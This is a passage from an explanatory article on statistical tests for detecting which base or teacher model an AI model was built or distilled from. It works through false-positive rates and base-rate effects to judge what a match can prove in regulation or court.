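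The model Dream-7B learned from both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Jang and colleagues found that its writing became more similar to that of both models during that training, and that the similarity lasted in four later models built from Dream-7B. However, they already knew which models were the teachers, and they measured only the change in similarity, without using SCOUT to reach a verdict. A similar measure might help a regulator check the teachers a developer has declared, but finding an undeclared one would be much harder.

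It is also unclear which teacher the tests would identify if one model wrote the answers and another rewrote them. The distinction would have mattered under New York's repealed distillation clause.

### What a match proves

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if true cases are rare. Suppose a regulator uses Stemma to search 10,000 models for descendants of one source, at the cut-off that gives a 1% false-positive rate. For simplicity, assume the source has no other relatives among them.

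| Models that descend from the source | Descendants flagged | Unrelated models flagged | Flagged models that are descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 439 | 95 | 82% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 44 | about 100 | 31% |

The test is equally accurate in both rows, but the second row has far fewer descendants to find and slightly more unrelated models that the test could flag by mistake. The regulator would also miss 61 descendants in the first row and six in the second.

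The 1% figure is uncertain because it rests on about six false alarms among 672 unrelated pairs. If the pairs were independent, that count would be consistent with a true rate between 0.3% and 1.9%, but they aren't, because each model appears in many pairs. At a rate of 1.9%, only 71% of the flagged models would be descendants in the first case and 19% in the second.

The tests for identifying a model's teacher rest on even less data. SCOUT produced no false accusations in 19 mathematics cases, but a method with a 15% false accusation rate would produce the same result about once in 20 tries. If 5% of the 10,000 models had learned from a particular teacher, that rate would lead to 1,425 false accusations, about three for every correct one.

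A match means much more when there is already a reason for suspicion. By Stemma's figures, a match makes the odds that two models are related about 88 times higher. If other evidence already puts the probability that a company used a certain base at 50%, a match raises it to 99%. Evidence like the Kimi name that users found in Cursor's software could justify such a starting point. If both models' weights are public, a regulator can also compare them after a match, which should remove most of the false alarms.

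These calculations assume that the developer isn't trying to hide the model's origins. Stemma's test excludes developers who adapt a model to avoid detection, and Jang and colleagues leave deliberate evasion to future work. A determined developer could probably weaken the signals. Regulators can make this harder by keeping their test questions private, but they shouldn't treat a negative result as clearing the developer.

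A match can therefore justify an inquiry but is weak as the only proof. An ordinary civil claim in the US has to be more likely true than not, and a 31% chance that a flagged model is a descendant doesn't meet that standard. The 82% figure appears to meet it, but it depends on how many of the models searched are descendants, which a court usually couldn't know. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the sole basis for enforcement. Even a proven relationship may be legal, since many licences allow anyone to build on the original model.

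If a test finds a match, the regulator could require the developer to produce receipts for bought answers, the original files of its base model, and training records like those Upstage presented in South Korea. It could also ask the owner of the suspected teacher model to search its customer logs. If any of these records showed an undeclared base or teacher, the regulator could rely on them in court without having to defend the test's error rate.
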